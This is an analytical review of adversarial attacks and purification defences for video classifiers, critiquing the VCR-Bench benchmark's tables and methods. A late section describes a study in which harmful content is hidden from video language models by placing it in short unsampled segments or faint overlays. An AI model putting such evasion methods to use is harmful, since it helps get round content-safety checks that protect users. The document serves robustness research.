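Researchers have tested their defences on different networks, videos and attacks, so nobody can rank the defences by their published scores. Plinskiy and colleagues built VCR-Bench to run classifiers, attacks and defences under one protocol. In their results, the best of six simple defences raised accuracy under iterative FGSM only from 5.2% to 14.0%. Their defence table leaves out the diffusion purifiers and the effect of each defence on clean accuracy, though readers can estimate that effect from the other figures.

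### Why published scores disagree

Temporal shuffling, which changes the order of a clip's frames before classification, has produced very different scores. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Study | Test videos | Budget | Attacker unaware of shuffling | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, I3D | 1,900 from Kinetics-400 that four networks all labelled correctly | 4/255 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
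| Jiang and colleagues | 101 from UCF101 that their networks labelled correctly | 4/255 | 84.1 | 5.9 |
| Tang and colleagues | 500 from UCF101 that the classifier labelled correctly | 8/255 | 74 | 6 |

Plinskiy and colleagues measured a score of 5.3% under iterative FGSM on 100 random Kinetics-400 videos. This score depends most on whether the attacker knows of the defence, but also on other choices.

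The effect of shuffling a clip's frames depends on how they were sampled. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) mostly uses 16 consecutive frames from a random point in the video, while *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) spreads 16 frames evenly over the whole video. At 25 frames per second, 16 consecutive frames cover about 0.6 seconds and look much alike, so their order hardly matters. In a ten-second video, evenly spread frames are about 0.6 seconds apart, so shuffling them puts the action out of order.

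The effects of clip length and network design can be hard to separate. Hwang and colleagues used 16-frame clips for X3D and 32-frame clips for their other three networks. Shuffling protected X3D much less than I3D, and the shorter clips may be part of the reason.

Averaging scores over clips can make an attack look weak. If a classifier averages over ten clips and the attacker has altered only one, the right label still scores highest on the other nine.

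Attack budgets are not always comparable either. Ramesh Babu and colleagues report the mean change per pixel rather than the largest change. A mean of two grey levels could mean that every pixel changed by two or that one pixel in 50 changed by 100. They also allowed their black-box attack up to 10,000 queries per video, while VCR-Bench allows black-box attacks 200 iterations.

The number and size of an attack's steps matter even when the budget is the same. Hwang and colleagues ran iterative FGSM for 30 steps of one-thirtieth of the budget, or 0.13 grey levels each. Kinfu and Vidal's rule gives a best step of about one grey level for that budget, though they derived it for a different network. The small steps still cut undefended I3D's accuracy to 0.3%, but they may have pushed many videos only just past the decision boundary, where shuffling could easily restore the correct classification.

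Preselection favours defences that alter the video. Hwang and colleagues kept fewer than half of the 4,000 videos they first drew. The videos they kept are probably easier than average, so they should also be easier to classify after shuffling.

The definition of robust accuracy varies too. Tang and colleagues measure it only on the videos that the attack fooled. Suppose an attack fools half the videos, and a defence restores the correct label on half of those and keeps it on 95% of the rest. Their measure gives 50%, but the defended classifier labels 72.5% of all the attacked videos correctly.

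### How VCR-Bench runs a test

VCR-Bench includes 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences that process the input. For each test, the software does the following:

1. It decodes the video and samples clips by a fixed rule, so that repeated runs use the same frames.
2. It applies the defence, if there is one, and then resizes, crops and normalises the clips as the model requires.
3. It combines the model's scores for the clips into one label.
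4. It runs the attack until a stopping condition is met or the iterations run out. Adaptive attacks query the defended classifier, and the others query the undefended one.

The main experiments use 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos. White-box attacks have a budget of 8/255, and iterative ones take 20 steps. VCR-Bench does not select videos by whether a model classifies them correctly, so clean accuracy keeps its usual meaning.

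### Results for undefended models

The table gives results, averaged over attacks, for eight of the 19 models that Plinskiy and colleagues report. The first three numeric columns are percentages.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Mean attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| TAdaFormer | 80.0 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 18.9 |
| Video Swin | 74.8 | 62.0 | 28.4 | 13.5 |
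| TSN | 67.8 | 58.4 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| TSM | 63.1 | 54.9 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| TSM with non-local blocks | 62.6 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 14.4 |
| TANet | 60.6 | 67.0 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0 | 76.9 | 10.8 | 15.7 |

UniFormerV2 has the highest clean accuracy of all 19 models but only moderate robust accuracy. TAdaFormer has the highest robust accuracy, 12 points above the next model. Eleven models have robust accuracy between 24% and 29%, which is too close to rank them because the margin of error with 100 videos can be as large as nine points either way.

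The averages also combine strong and weak attacks. The defence table covers seven attacks, and undefended models keep less than 10% accuracy under five of them and about 66% under the other two. The average is 23.7%, and four fifths of it comes from the two weak attacks. The model table probably covers a similar mix, since its 19 models average 24.9%. If so, TAdaFormer's average of 40.4% does not mean it would classify 40% of videos correctly under a strong attack.

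If every run had used the same 100 videos, clean accuracies would be whole percentages, but UniFormerV2's is 86.73%. Some runs must have used other videos or failed to process some of the 100, so the models may not all have been tested on exactly the same set.

### Does temporal aggregation explain the differences?

Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that robustness depends mainly on how a model combines evidence across frames. TAdaFormer adapts its processing to the content of the clip over time, which they think makes it harder to manipulate.

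TANet is a counterexample, because it also adapts its temporal processing to the video but has one of the lowest robust accuracies. The two versions of TSM fit the explanation better. One adds non-local blocks, which let a network relate distant parts of a clip. Adding them barely changed clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 6 points, though that could be chance with so few videos. The blocks also link distant positions within a single frame, so temporal processing may not be the cause of the difference.

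TAdaFormer's lead may also partly reflect attacks that ended too soon. Attacks on it used an average of 18.9 of the 20 allowed steps, so many probably reached the limit. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that a model can appear robust because the attack was not fully optimised.

They also point out that perturbations against TAdaFormer are larger. The mean squared errors correspond to a typical change of about 4.0 grey levels per pixel, compared with 3.2 for UniFormerV2. But an attack that runs longer can build up a larger perturbation, so the larger size may not be separate evidence of robustness. Running several hundred steps against both models would show how much of TAdaFormer's lead remains. To test the role of temporal aggregation, researchers could train versions of one network that differ only in their temporal module.

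### Results for six defences

The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over models. The clean accuracies are estimates, explained below. MI-FGSM is iterative FGSM with momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on fooling image-quality metrics. The Zhang attack shown here limits visible change as measured by the perceptual metric DISTS. StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

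| Defence | Clean (estimate) | Iterative FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | Zhang (DISTS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| Crop and resize | 74 | 9.2 | 16.1 | 56.0 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Flip | 74 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 68 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 34.7 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Rotation | 69 | 14.0 | 22.5 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| Shuffling | 74 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 24.9 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
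| Temporal median | 70 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 61.8 | 60.5 |

Rotation did best against the two FGSM attacks and the Korhonen attack. Cropping and resizing did best against the two weak attacks and nearly matched rotation against the Korhonen attack. The temporal median, which combines pixel values from neighbouring frames, was worse than no defence under every attack. A second Zhang attack, which uses a different perceptual measure, LPIPS, was the strongest. Rotation also did best against this attack, but reached only 8.0% accuracy.

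### What the defences cost on clean video

Plinskiy and colleagues do not include defended clean accuracy in the table, but rearranging the equation that links robust accuracy and ASR gives an estimate:

defended clean accuracy ≈ defended robust accuracy / (1 − ASR)

With rotation, the Korhonen attack had a success rate of 16.8%, which gives an estimate of 58.0 / 0.832, or 69.7%. StAdv's rate was 7.7%, which gives 63.5 / 0.923, or 68.8%. The other defences also give similar estimates across most attacks, which suggests that the method works. The exception is the LPIPS attack, which gives about 54% without any defence instead of 74%. The LPIPS runs may have covered different models or videos, so the 8.0% for rotation may not be comparable with the other results.

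On these estimates, rotation lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points, blur by 6 and the temporal median by 4. Cropping, flipping and shuffling barely lower it. The small effect of shuffling fits the earlier evidence that Kinetics labels depend little on the order of frames.

Rotation lowers accuracy on clean video by 5 points, so it is worthwhile only if attacks are fairly common. Against iterative FGSM, it reduces total mistakes only when more than about a third of incoming videos are attacked. Against the Korhonen attack, a tenth is enough. Cropping and resizing helps less against iterative FGSM, but it may still be worthwhile because it barely lowers accuracy on clean video.

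### Why rotation stops one attack and not another

Rotation cuts the Korhonen attack's success rate from 87.5% without a defence to 16.8%, but it cuts iterative FGSM's only from 93.0% to 79.4%.

The attacks may differ in how far they push a video past the decision boundary. Suppose one attack leaves the wrong class ahead by 1 point and another leaves it ahead by 10. If rotation cuts that lead by 3 points, it restores the right label in the first case but not in the second. Both attacks succeeded before the defence, so their success rates alone would not show this difference.

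Which defences work also depends on the type of perturbation. The three most effective defences against the Korhonen attack were rotation, resizing and blurring, which all blend neighbouring pixels. Flipping only mirrors the frame, and it barely helped. This suggests that the Korhonen perturbations rely on fine detail that blending destroys. Blurring did nothing against iterative FGSM, so that attack either does not need such fine detail or produces a pattern that survives the blur.

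An adaptive attack can search for such a pattern. Plinskiy and colleagues write that they ran adaptive attacks where a defence was differentiable or they could approximate it, and that they mark the other runs as non-adaptive, but the defence table contains no such marks. The iterative FGSM attack on shuffling was probably adaptive, because the result of 5.3% is close to the scores that Jiang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues measured with adaptive attacks, and far below those they measured with attackers unaware of the defence. It is less clear whether the Korhonen attack took rotation into account, so 58.0% may overstate the protection against an informed attacker.

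### Gaps in the published comparison

The defence table covers six of the ten defences, omitting JPEG compression, randomised smoothing and two diffusion purifiers, VideoPure and FreqPure. VideoPure did much better than shuffling against adaptive attacks in its developers' tests, so an independent test would be especially useful. The table also omits run time and memory use, although Plinskiy and colleagues say the benchmark measures both.

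Half of the 14 attacks are also missing from the table. They include Square Attack and a gradient-estimation attack, both black-box, as well as StyleFool and BMTC, which Plinskiy and colleagues give as their two examples of video-specific attacks. All seven attacks in the table originated in work on still images.

The paper lists its models by architecture and does not identify any as adversarially trained. The comparison therefore cannot show whether purification beats adversarial training, or whether the two work better together. The 14 attacks include neither a plain contrast or brightness change nor Pony and colleagues' flickering attack.

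It is feasible to test many defences against both attackers who know about the defence and attackers who don't. *Guardians of Image Quality*, an earlier benchmark from the same research group, tested 30 defences for image-quality metrics against 14 attacks in adaptive and non-adaptive settings.

### When there is no added perturbation

Purification assumes that an attacker has added something to the video that the defence can remove. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested 11 defences of this general kind on five video language models, which give written answers to questions about a video. The attacks hid sexual, violent or criminal content from the models. Some placed it in a short segment that the frame sampler would probably miss. Others put it in every frame, as a small inset or a transparent overlay, and relied on the model discarding it during processing.

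All the test videos had already fooled the undefended model, so any detection counted as a success for the defence. The defended models detected the harmful content in 4.9% of videos when the attack relied on sampling, and in 3.0% when the content was in every frame. A filter cannot recover frames that the sampler never selected. An overlay contains no adversarial noise for a filter to remove, and filtering may even blur the harmful content.

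The choice of model explained 25.4% of the variation in detection rates and the choice of defence only 3.1%. The 3.1% may understate the value of a defence that helps only certain models, because effects that depend on the combination of model and defence fall into the 54.2% of the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained.

Changing the models themselves helped more. These models compress the visual information in each frame to save computation. When Zhu and colleagues removed or reduced this compression in tests with two of the defences, detection of content present in every frame rose from 4.8% to 11.0%. They do not give the false alarm rate on harmless videos, so it is unclear whether the models became better at recognising harmful content or more likely to report it in any video.

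### What a defence study should report

To judge whether a defence is worth its cost, readers need at least the following:

- Clean accuracy with and without the defence, on the same ordinary test videos and not only on those the classifier already gets right.
- Accuracy under each attack as a share of all test videos, with videos misclassified before the attack counted as errors. Union accuracy should accompany any average over attacks.
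- The attack's budget, number of steps and step size, and results with more steps to check that the attack has stopped improving.
- Results against an attacker who does not know of the defence and one who does, with each result clearly labelled.
- The clip length, the spacing of frames and the number of clips per video.
- Accuracy under noise and low contrast at several severities, with and without the defence.
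- The added time and memory per video.

At a clean accuracy of about 74%, a study also needs roughly 600 videos per condition to distinguish a 5-point loss from chance variation. Fewer are enough if it tests both versions on the same videos and reports how many labels changed in each direction. With 100 videos per condition and no such pairing, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, more than twice the estimated accuracy loss from rotation.
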